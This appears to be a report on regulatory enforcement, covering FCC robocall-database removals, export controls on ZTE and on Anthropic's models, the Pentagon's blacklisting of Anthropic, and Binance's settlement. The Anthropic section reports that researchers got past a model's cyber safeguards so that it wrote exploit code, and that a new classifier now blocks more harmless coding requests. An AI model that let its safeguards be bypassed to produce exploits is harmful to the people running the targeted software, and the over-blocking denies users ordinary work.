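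For most defects, the FCC first notifies the provider and gives it a chance to fix the problem. It then issues an order allowing another 14 days, and removes the provider's filing if the problem remains. For wilful violations, it skips the first step and allows ten days. A provider that ignores these notices loses its access to the network, whereas a fine may go unpaid if the Justice Department never sues.

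### Removals since 2022

The FCC began its first removals from the Robocall Mitigation Database in 2022 with orders to seven providers, listed in Cloud Communications Alliance's *FCC Enforcement Bureau Orders 7 Providers to Show Cause*. One of them, Global UC, had filed general technical information instead of a plan, and the FCC removed it that year. In February 2024 the FCC removed 12 more, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Enforcement Bureau Removes Carriers From Robocall Mitigation Database* (2024). They included the business arm of the Vietnamese operator Viettel and the Saudi operator Mobily, so the FCC was able to use removal against companies from which an American court would struggle to collect a fine.

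Removals jumped in August 2025. The FCC (2025) had ordered 2,411 providers in December 2024 to correct their filings or explain themselves. It removed 185 of them on 6 August and 1,203 on 25 August. Together these made up about 13.7% of all filings, according to the software company TransNexus in *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025). The FCC left about a thousand others on the list, many of which had presumably corrected their filings. If so, the threat of removal changed more behaviour than years of fines had, although most of the change was in paperwork.

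Mondaq's *FCC First National Security Cited for Removal from Robocall Mitigation Database* points out that the August orders rested on missing information, not on the calls the companies had carried. All of the first 185 companies had appeared in at least one traceback, as the source of a suspicious call, as its entry point into the country or as a company that did not respond to the traceback. The FCC did not say the same of the other 1,203, and some of them may have been dormant or merely careless. The agency has removed more than 1,400 providers since January 2025, almost all of them in August.

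The removals in 2026 have been smaller and more often aimed at suspicious traffic. Belthrough, for example, received a notice about suspected illegal calls in September 2025 and a formal finding in February 2026. It did not respond and kept transmitting such calls until the FCC removed it in March, according to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). On 2 September, the FCC (2026) removed 14 of the 35 providers it had warned in March, because their filings were defective. It removed another provider, Mexico IP Phone, on 16 October, according to D'Attaray's *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (2026).

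The latest group shows how slow the process can be. The state attorneys general's Anti-Robocall Multistate Task Force (2025) sent a warning letter to a provider called Advantage Investors in August 2025. On 29 September 2025, the FCC sent notices to the company and eight others because they had ignored traceback requests, despite certifying to the FCC that they would answer them. Eleven months later, the FCC's *Advantage Investors LLC* (2026) gave all nine a final 14 days. According to Keith's *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (2026), the FCC removed eight of them, including Advantage Investors, on 13 November 2026 and told other carriers to block them within two days.

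### Effect on the number of calls

There is no good public estimate of how many calls the removals have stopped. The best evidence that cut-offs work comes from a related order. In July 2022 the FCC told carriers to stop carrying traffic from a network of companies that sold fake car warranties and had made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021. The agency later reported that car-warranty robocalls had fallen by 99%. Ohio's attorney general sued the same network, also in July 2022, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the order, but a drop that large would be hard to explain without it.

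The total number of robocalls has changed much less. YouMail, a company that sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 58 billion robocalls in 2019 and about 53 billion in 2024. These figures are a rough guide to fraud because they include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, and they end before the mass removals. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* still describes billions of illegal calls a month. Cutting off one operation seems to stop its calls, while other callers find new routes or new things to sell.

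### Companies that came back under new names

A removed provider can try to register again as a different company. In 2023 the FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies that had already received orders to stop carrying illegal calls. The three had different names but shared staff, internet addresses and customers. The FCC also suspects that some people register companies that do not yet operate, so that a removed provider can restart under a name already on the list.

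Three of the eight providers removed in November 2026, Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream, had registered on the same day in April 2024 and received consecutive numbers. One agent may simply have filed for all three, but other carriers could look for this kind of pattern before they accept a new company's calls.

Registration is cheap. The FCC has adopted a $100 filing fee, but it had not taken effect as of July 2026. In its July proposal, the FCC asks whether to require each provider to supply a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if a court orders the provider to pay a fine. This would make fines easier to collect, and the owner of a removed provider would have to persuade a bank to back the next company. The FCC also asks whether to ban the people behind removed companies, since banning a company by name does little to stop its owner. Both measures could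 burden small, honest providers, and the FCC is considering an exemption for companies with a few years of history.

The proposal would also shorten the response time for serious violations from ten days to five, and it raises the possibility of removing the worst offenders without first letting them respond. Faster removal would have stopped Belthrough sooner. It would also increase the damage from mistakes, because a removed provider's lawful customers lose the ability to call most people. For that reason, the FCC wants removed providers to notify their customers.

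### The fake Biden calls and Lingo Telecom

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's opponents, arranged the calls. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

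The calls were traced to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put them on the network. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurances and given the calls an A, the highest grade, though the caller had no right to the number. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal traffic and warned that other carriers could block its traffic if it did not comply. Two days later the agency ruled that AI-generated voices fall under the existing restrictions on robocalls with artificial voices.

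The FCC proposed a fine of $2 million in May, and Lingo settled for $1 million in August, seven months after the calls. Lingo also agreed to give calls an A-level attestation only when it had itself supplied the customer's number, and to check its customers' identities and businesses against independent records. There is little public evidence of how well it has kept to these terms.

Kramer's own fine was $6 million. After a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025, he told the Associated Press that he would not pay it. Lingo's business depended on the FCC's goodwill and on other carriers accepting its calls. Kramer had no such business to lose, which probably explains much of the difference in how they responded.

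### The challenge to fines without a jury

Larger carriers have challenged the FCC's power to fine them. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in many civil cases, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Jarkesy* that it barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing penalties for fraud through in-house judges. AT&T and Verizon used the same argument against the FCC, which had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. Both paid and then appealed. One appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine and another upheld Verizon's, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains.

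The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC on 4 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the fines needed no jury because "they did not create an obligation to pay" (NTD, *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Fines Against Wireless Carriers*). A carrier has to pay only after the government sues and proves its case to a jury. Roberts added that the right to a jury arises only if the Justice Department sues (Roll Call, *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process*, 2026).

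The FCC kept its power to issue fines because the fines are not binding. A large carrier that deals with the agency every week will often pay anyway, but a company that doesn't care what the agency thinks can wait for a lawsuit that may never come, which is roughly what the robocallers in the 2019 count had done. Removal from the database involves no payment, so the argument against the fines probably doesn't threaten it. A provider could still challenge its removal in court for lack of fair notice, though the FCC's repeated warnings help protect the agency against such a challenge.

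### Why the cut-off did not need the target's cooperation

A small provider can reach most phones only if other carriers accept its calls. The FCC can therefore stop it by ordering those carriers to refuse its calls, without finding its owner, seizing its money or getting a reply. American export controls rely on a similar dependence when they forbid suppliers to sell to a named company.

The carriers that must implement a removal order are much easier to regulate than its target. Many have networks, customers and money to lose, and all of them need to stay on the list. The FCC can also punish carriers that disobey. In April 2026, it proposed fining the carrier Voxbeam for accepting calls from an unlisted foreign provider. The order is easy to follow because a carrier only has to check whether a name is on the list, not judge whether particular calls are illegal.

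These carriers also have little reason to resist the order or lobby against it, because a typical removed provider brings a large carrier a tiny share of its revenue. They might fight much harder to keep a customer worth billions of dollars, as a frontier developer is to its suppliers.

The FCC's power to remove carriers from the Robocall Mitigation Database is effective enough to be useful for other purposes. In December 2025 the FCC ordered the Hong Kong or international arms of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom to explain why they should stay in the database. It acted out of concern for national security, although Congress had not designed the database for that purpose.

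## Export controls against ZTE and against AI models

Export controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs much of the American system. If a company breaks the rules, BIS can issue a denial order, which forbids anyone to supply that company with American products the rules cover. Like removal from the robocall database, a denial order relies on other firms to cut off the target, but in 2018 BIS used one against a company as large as ZTE, which had about 75,000 employees.

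### ZTE's false letters

For years, ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, used American equipment to help build telecom networks in Iran, violating the US embargo. It also shipped equipment to North Korea. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to a record penalty of $1.19 billion (Federal Register, *Order Activating Denial Order*, 2018). It had to pay $892 million of this, and BIS suspended the other $300 million for a seven-year probation. A court appointed an outside monitor to check and report on its compliance. ZTE also accepted a seven-year denial order that BIS would activate only if the company broke the settlement or the export rules again, according to Orrick's *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* (2018).

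ZTE told BIS in November 2016, and again in July 2017, that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees who took part in the scheme. BIS asked for proof on 2 February 2018, and on 6 March ZTE admitted that its letters contained false statements. It had not sent the promised reprimands until about a month after BIS asked, and all but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonus, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Order Activating Denial Order*. ZTE sent the second letter four months after the settlement, so even a record penalty had not stopped it from making false statements to BIS.

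### The ban and its reversal

BIS activated the denial order on 15 April 2018. By early May, ZTE had announced that all its major operating activities had ceased (Thompson Hine, 2018). The ban worked so fast because Qualcomm and other American companies supplied critical parts for ZTE's phones and network equipment (Compliance Week), and the order covered software too. A manufacturer can't redesign a phone around a different chip in a few weeks. The suppliers had strong reasons to obey because they would have faced penalties if they had kept selling.

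BIS also acted quickly because most of the legal work was already done. ZTE had agreed to the ban in advance, and the agency issued the order ten weeks after requesting proof, whereas the original investigation had taken years.

On 13 May, four weeks into the ban, President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast". Thompson Hine notes that he did so against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials. Trump complained that China had lost too many jobs, and a day later he linked the case to the trade deal he was negotiating with Xi.

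The two sides reached a settlement in June. ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which the government could take if the company broke the new terms. This brought the total, including the 2017 payment, to about $2.3 billion. ZTE also agreed, as JD Supra describes, to replace its directors and senior management and accept a new ten-year denial order, again suspended. For ten years it would have to employ a compliance team that the Commerce Department selected and that reported to the department. Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE deposited the escrow money (US Department of Commerce, 2018).

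These terms gave the government far more control over ZTE than the 2017 settlement had, and it's hard to imagine the company accepting them without the ban. It's less clear whether they changed ZTE's conduct. In March 2022, in a case about visa fraud, a federal judge in Texas found that ZTE had violated its probation, but he let the probation end on schedule.

The reversal damaged the credibility of US export controls, though nobody can measure by how much. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had justified the ban by saying that ZTE had lied repeatedly and that its behaviour "cannot be ignored" (US Department of Commerce, 2018). Within a month, the president was treating the ban as something to trade. The Senate voted to restore it, but negotiators dropped the provision from the final bill. A company facing a similar order could reasonably conclude that it should lobby the White House first and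 fix its compliance later. In the deterrence formula, the penalty *F* was the loss of the whole company, but its probability *p* now had to account for the chance that the president would step in.

Part of the problem was the size of the sanction. A ban that can destroy a large company also hurts its workers, its American suppliers and the phone network operators that depend on its equipment, all of whom have reason to ask the government to relent. If the government cannot tolerate that harm for more than a few weeks, its threat is weaker than it appears.

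### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, an American AI developer. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

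Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a probable misunderstanding and disputed its basis, but said the company would comply.

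The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick said he feared Anthropic's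 models might reach such services, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

Lutnick acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If so, suspending Fable left attackers able to get almost all of the same capabilities elsewhere.

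Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, and Anthropic reports that the government's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Commerce may have had secret intelligence that contradicted this conclusion, but it published none, and Anthropic complained of receiving only verbal evidence of the problem.

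The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three commitments that Lutnick gave as his reason for withdrawing the controls. Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

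Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. It had been working with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this would probably have happened anyway. Still, the order produced a specific technical change in less than three weeks, far faster than xAI acted on its promise to publish a safety framework.

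ZTE and Anthropic were subject to the same body of law, but only the order against Anthropic depended on the company's own compliance. ZTE could do nothing to keep its suppliers selling. Anthropic had to switch off its own models, and it did so within hours because it was willing to obey an order it thought wrong. A developer with contempt for the regulator could have left its model running and challenged the order in court, though its managers would have risked prosecution.

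### Doubts about the legal authority

Such a developer would have had serious arguments. Fable's users send requests to a model on a remote computer and receive its answers, but never the model itself. Mayer Brown points out that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought the agency lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of close American allies.

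Six days after the order, four members of Congress, two from each party, raised further questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before issuing the order.

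Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The order's withdrawal on 30 June may have left the court with little to decide. Such a case would be difficult even if the order were still in force, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the law usually used to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but not merely that the decision was unreasonable. Whether the government had the power to issue the order remains an open question, and BIS could send another similar letter.

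### OpenAI's delayed release

On 26 June, two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested the limit, and it objected to this kind of access process becoming "the long-term default". According to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), the company set the general release for 9 July, so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

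No order backed the request. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had at the time announced a plan to evaluate models but hadn't yet worked out the process.

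OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, as the company said, but the government had just made a competitor withdraw its best model overnight, and OpenAI's lawyers must have known that it could send another letter. Ayres and Braithwaite expected the severe sanctions at the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid to induce this kind of cooperation, but they assumed that a firm could tell what would trigger those sanctions. In June 2026 OpenAI had no published standard to meet, so the safest course was to do whatever officials asked.

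### Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon, which had agreed in July 2025 to pay it up to $200 million over two years. Governments can influence a developer by deciding what to buy from it and on what terms. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws.

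According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

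Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. This was an attempt at a third-party cut-off, which goes well beyond choosing another supplier. It could have been devastating because Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all also work for the Pentagon.

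Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no legal power to impose the wider boycott. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, and was arguing only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier.

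The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

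Lin's reasoning seems stronger on the facts. Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract, and the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a forbidden use. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for secret work while those limits applied, and it kept negotiating a new contract with the company after blacklisting it. But Katsas was answering a narrower question about how much risk a defence secretary must tolerate from a supplier that might change its next model. Courts usually leave such judgments to the executive. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation during the case, partly because the United States was then in an active military conflict.

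The exclusion hurt Anthropic without achieving what the Pentagon wanted. The company told the court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It has given no sign of dropping either limit. A procurement threat works best on a company that needs the government's money more than it values what it must give up. Anthropic had many other customers and considered the limits essential to its purpose.

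### Emergency power without published criteria

Anthropic, which had the highest grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index, behaved as an objector in both disputes. It gave its reasons, went to court over the Pentagon's measures and obeyed the export order while disputing it. The Pentagon was punishing it for keeping a safety restriction. Officials can use export controls and procurement rules as easily against a cautious developer as against a reckless one.

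There is still a good argument that a government needs some power of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic had decided against a wide release of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it widely. Another developer might release such a model or publish its weights, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. The article proposes that regulators test the most capable models before release and have the power to pause them.

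The argument for acting first and explaining later is that a mistaken suspension only deprives customers of a product for a few weeks, while a mistaken delay could let criminals or a hostile army attack hospitals and power grids. An official who has just heard of a serious flaw can't spend six months writing a rule. On this view, Lutnick's order was defensible even if the flaw later proved minor, because he couldn't be sure it was minor on 12 June.

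But this reasoning would justify suspending almost any advanced model. Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around its safeguards, and that the standard applied to Fable would halt nearly every new release in the industry. An official with this power must therefore choose which flawed models to suspend. Without published criteria, nobody outside the department can check whether the official chose a model because it was dangerous, for political reasons, or because its flaw was reported to the minister first.

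The Pentagon dispute led many people to suspect that the order was politically motivated. Just Security's legal analysis reports speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, because Commerce had not explained why it restricted only that company's models. However, the warning came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, and Commerce lifted the order fairly quickly. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model. The suspicion is unproven, but it is hard to dispel because Commerce kept its order and evidence private.

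Secrecy may also discourage the behaviour that safety norms are meant to promote. Anthropic had warned the public about Mythos's hacking abilities and had let the government test Fable before release. Dawn quotes a person close to the company as saying that officials had approved the launch. If openness and prior approval don't protect a developer, a less scrupulous one may say as little as possible about what its models can do.

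A government can act quickly without acting in secret. The FCC publishes its grounds for removing a phone carrier and normally gives the carrier a short deadline to respond. For a dangerous AI model, a government might have to suspend access first, but it could still publish the test in advance, show the developer its evidence within days, and let the order expire unless an independent evaluator confirmed the danger. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if it is part of a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. A developer that rejected safety norms would probably fight any such order, and the government would have a better chance of winning if it could show it had applied the same test to everyone.

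## Financial regulators against Binance and Wells Fargo

Financial regulators rarely need emergency powers like the ones the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, because their ordinary powers are strong. In most countries a company needs a licence to take deposits or run an exchange. To keep the licence, it must hold enough capital, check who its customers are and let government examiners read its books. If it falls short, the regulator can restrict its business without first proving a crime. The United States does not require frontier AI developers to hold a comparable licence.

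Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, served Americans for years without the registrations it needed. Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, was licensed but repeatedly failed to fix problems its regulators had pointed out.

### An exchange without a headquarters

Changpeng Zhao launched Binance in 2017, and it soon became the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. For years he maintained that it had no headquarters, and he once said its office was wherever he sat. News reports often called the company Maltese, until Malta's financial regulator announced in 2020 that it had never licensed Binance.

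The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued Binance, Zhao and the former compliance chief, Samuel Lim, in March 2023. The CFTC (2023) accused the company and its founder of wilfully evading American law. In its complaint, quoted by CryptoNewz (2023), it alleged that Binance deliberately used a maze of companies to hide who controlled the exchange and where it was. This made regulators' work harder, because each had to establish whether it had authority over Binance before it could ask about anything else.

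In 2019 Binance announced it would block American customers and opened a separate exchange for them. It then worked to keep the most valuable ones on the main exchange. According to the Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, Zhao and other executives planned to help these customers open new accounts in the names of offshore companies. Employees phoned them and encouraged them to supply information suggesting they were not in the United States. BNN Bloomberg's *The most striking claims in the CFTC's lawsuit against Binance* describes a guide on Binance's website that taught beginners about VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

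Binance discussed all this in writing. An employee told Zhao in October 2020 that a single Chicago trading firm accounted for 12% of the exchange's volume. According to Fortune's *As the crypto industry warns of offshoring, Binance represents the worst-case scenario* (2023), Zhao's answer was to make sure that the firm did not connect from an American internet address. He also told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". xAI did much the same with its turbines in Memphis, acting first and seeking permission later, although it had at least an arguable exemption.

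### How American law reached Binance

Binance's lack of a headquarters protected it less than Zhao may have hoped, because the relevant laws depend on where the customers are. A business that moves money for Americans has to register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and run an anti-money-laundering programme. Binance did neither. Until August 2021 a new customer could trade after giving only an email address, and the company never reported a suspicious transaction to FinCEN.

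Sanctions law applied for the same reason. Binance's software paired buyers and sellers automatically, and the company knew it had many customers in both the United States and Iran. The software was bound to pair some of them with each other. Between January 2018 and May 2022, it matched more than $898 million of trades between Americans and people living in Iran. Americans were the largest national group on the exchange, so Binance could not escape American law without giving up a large part of its business.

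With the internal messages, prosecutors could prove that Binance knowingly broke the law, which is the hardest thing to prove in a case like this. They also obtained recordings of meetings in which executives discussed American legal requirements. The Justice Department reduced Binance's credit for cooperation because the company was slow to hand over the recordings.

Zhao was personally at risk too. He lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so he could perhaps have avoided trial by staying there. But banks and large trading firms would probably have abandoned an exchange whose owner was a fugitive. He also had a recent example of what a trial could bring. On 2 November 2023 a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the rival exchange FTX, of stealing his customers' money. Zhao's offence was much less serious, but 19 days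 later he pleaded guilty in a Seattle court to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. Binance pleaded guilty the same day, eight months after the CFTC sued and six years after the exchange opened.

### The $4.3 billion settlement

Binance settled with four agencies at once. Besides FinCEN, the Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), took part.

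| Agency | Stated amount | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $4.32 billion | Guilty plea; a monitor for three years |
| FinCEN | $3.4 billion | A monitor for five years; complete exit from the United States; a further $150 million if Binance breaks the terms |
| CFTC | $2.7 billion | Half is a penalty and half is trading fees that Binance gave up |
| OFAC | $969 million | Duties to prevent sanctions violations |

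The agencies' penalties against Binance add up to more than $11 billion, but the agencies counted many of the same payments, so the company paid about $4.3 billion in all. The Justice Department's share was a $1.8 billion fine and $2.5 billion in forfeited money.

This was one of the largest corporate penalties in American history, but it was only about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion in profit that Binance had made from American users. By the deterrence condition, a company that foresaw both figures would still have expected to gain by breaking the law unless it put its chance of punishment above 37%. Binance's real gain was larger, since heavy trading by Americans made the exchange more attractive to other users.

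Zhao resigned as chief executive and agreed to a $50 million fine. Blockworks' *Here are the details of Binance and Changpeng Zhao's plea deal* reports that he also accepted a ban on running Binance for three years from the appointment of a monitor. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, and in April 2024 the judge sentenced him to four months. He kept his stake in the company. Forbes put his fortune at about $33 billion that year, so the fine was less than 0.2% of it.

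### Why personal liability is different

Prison was the only part of the punishment that Zhao could not cover with money. A prison sentence avoids Coffee's deterrence trap because its threat doesn't depend on what the company can pay, and an executive can't pass the sentence on to shareholders. For a developer whose owner is extremely rich and treats fines as a business cost, personal liability may be one of the few threats that still matter.

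Individual responsibility is hard to prove in a large company, because the person who made a dangerous decision can often say that nobody told them about the danger. American food and drug law deals with this by making senior managers responsible for violations they had the power to prevent. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, though his fine was only $250. Since 2016, Britain has required each bank to tell the regulator which senior manager is responsible for each important part of its business, so that no one can later blame a committee.

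A similar rule for frontier developers could require each company to name the executive who approves the release of a model. That might help in situations like xAI's hearing in New York, where the company's witness could not answer for the safety team. The main objection is that the risk of prosecution may lead engineers and managers to avoid safety jobs or write less down. Zhao's case probably made some executives more careful about following the law, while others just became more careful about what they wrote in messages.

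### The pardon and the dropped lawsuit

The Securities and Exchange Commission did not join the settlement. It had sued Binance separately in June 2023, accusing the company of misleading regulators and mishandling customers' funds, and dropped the case in May 2025. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Binance attributes both decisions to a campaign of influence through the Trump family's cryptocurrency business.

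The Trump family has extensive ties to Binance. In a letter to the Justice Department and the Treasury, Democratic members of Congress Casten and Meeks (2026) cite a Bloomberg investigation that found Binance had written the code for USD1, a digital dollar that the Trumps' company issues. An Abu Dhabi fund later used USD1 to invest $2 billion in Binance. By early 2026, the exchange reportedly held 87% of all USD1 in circulation.

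None of this proves a bargain, because Binance may have benefited from a general change of policy. The commission had also dropped its case against Coinbase, an American exchange. The White House said the previous administration had prosecuted Zhao as part of a war on cryptocurrency. Even without a bargain, the pardon could weaken deterrence in the same way as the reversal of the ZTE ban.

The pardon had a narrow legal effect. Zhao had already left prison in September 2024, so it did not reduce his time there. It also covered only him, so Binance's guilty plea, payments and duty to accept monitors all remained.

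### The monitors

Binance, like ZTE, had to accept outside monitoring. Monitors are usually law firms or consultancies, and the company pays them although they report to the government. In May 2024 the Justice Department chose the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance to monitor Binance. crypto.news' *DOJ appoints Forensic Risk Alliance as Binance monitor* reports that the consultancy was selected over the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and gained access to Binance's internal records, offices and employees. Sullivan & Cromwell instead became Binance's monitor for FinCEN.

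Monitors have better access than any outside auditor of an AI company has had so far, but they can only report what they find, and the agency has to decide whether to act. In 2025 the Justice Department became much less enthusiastic about monitors. It ended the monitorship of the mining company Glencore early and dropped a requirement for one at Boeing (Weiss, 2026, *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors*). That September, Bloomberg Government's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025) reported that prosecutors were discussing an early end to Binance's monitorship too.

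Binance's earlier problem with sanctions appeared to return in February 2026, when *Binance fires top investigators who claim to have uncovered evidence* (Schwartz and Weiss, 2026) reported that the company had dismissed staff who said they had found violations of the sanctions on Iran. Other news organisations put the flow to Iran-linked wallets at up to $1.7 billion. Binance denies that it fired anyone for these findings. Its review traced about $126 million from one Hong Kong payments company, Blessed Trust, to wallets linked to Iran. The money had passed through several other wallets first, so the totals may differ partly because the investigators followed it through different numbers of steps.

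The public learned of these transactions from journalists and former employees. The monitors stayed silent when Senator Richard Blumenthal and reporters asked about them in April. They may have told the government everything, but their reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check. Casten and Meeks also cite reports that Binance had blocked many of Sullivan & Cromwell's earlier requests for information. If those reports are accurate, the company was obstructing a monitor it had accepted to avoid worse penalties.

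The government has since become more active. In May 2026, the Treasury asked Binance for records and employee interviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). In September, federal prosecutors in Manhattan sued to seize $61 million that they traced to Iranian oil sales through accounts at Binance. A week later, news broke that the same office was investigating Binance itself. The central question is whether the company knowingly allowed the trades, according to the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Binance under US investigation for alleged Iran sanctions violations*. Prosecutors have filed no new charges against the company.

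Both monitors still appear to be in place. Daodu (2026), in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*, says the Justice Department's monitorship ends in May 2027, which fits a three-year term that began in May 2024. FinCEN's should last until 2029.

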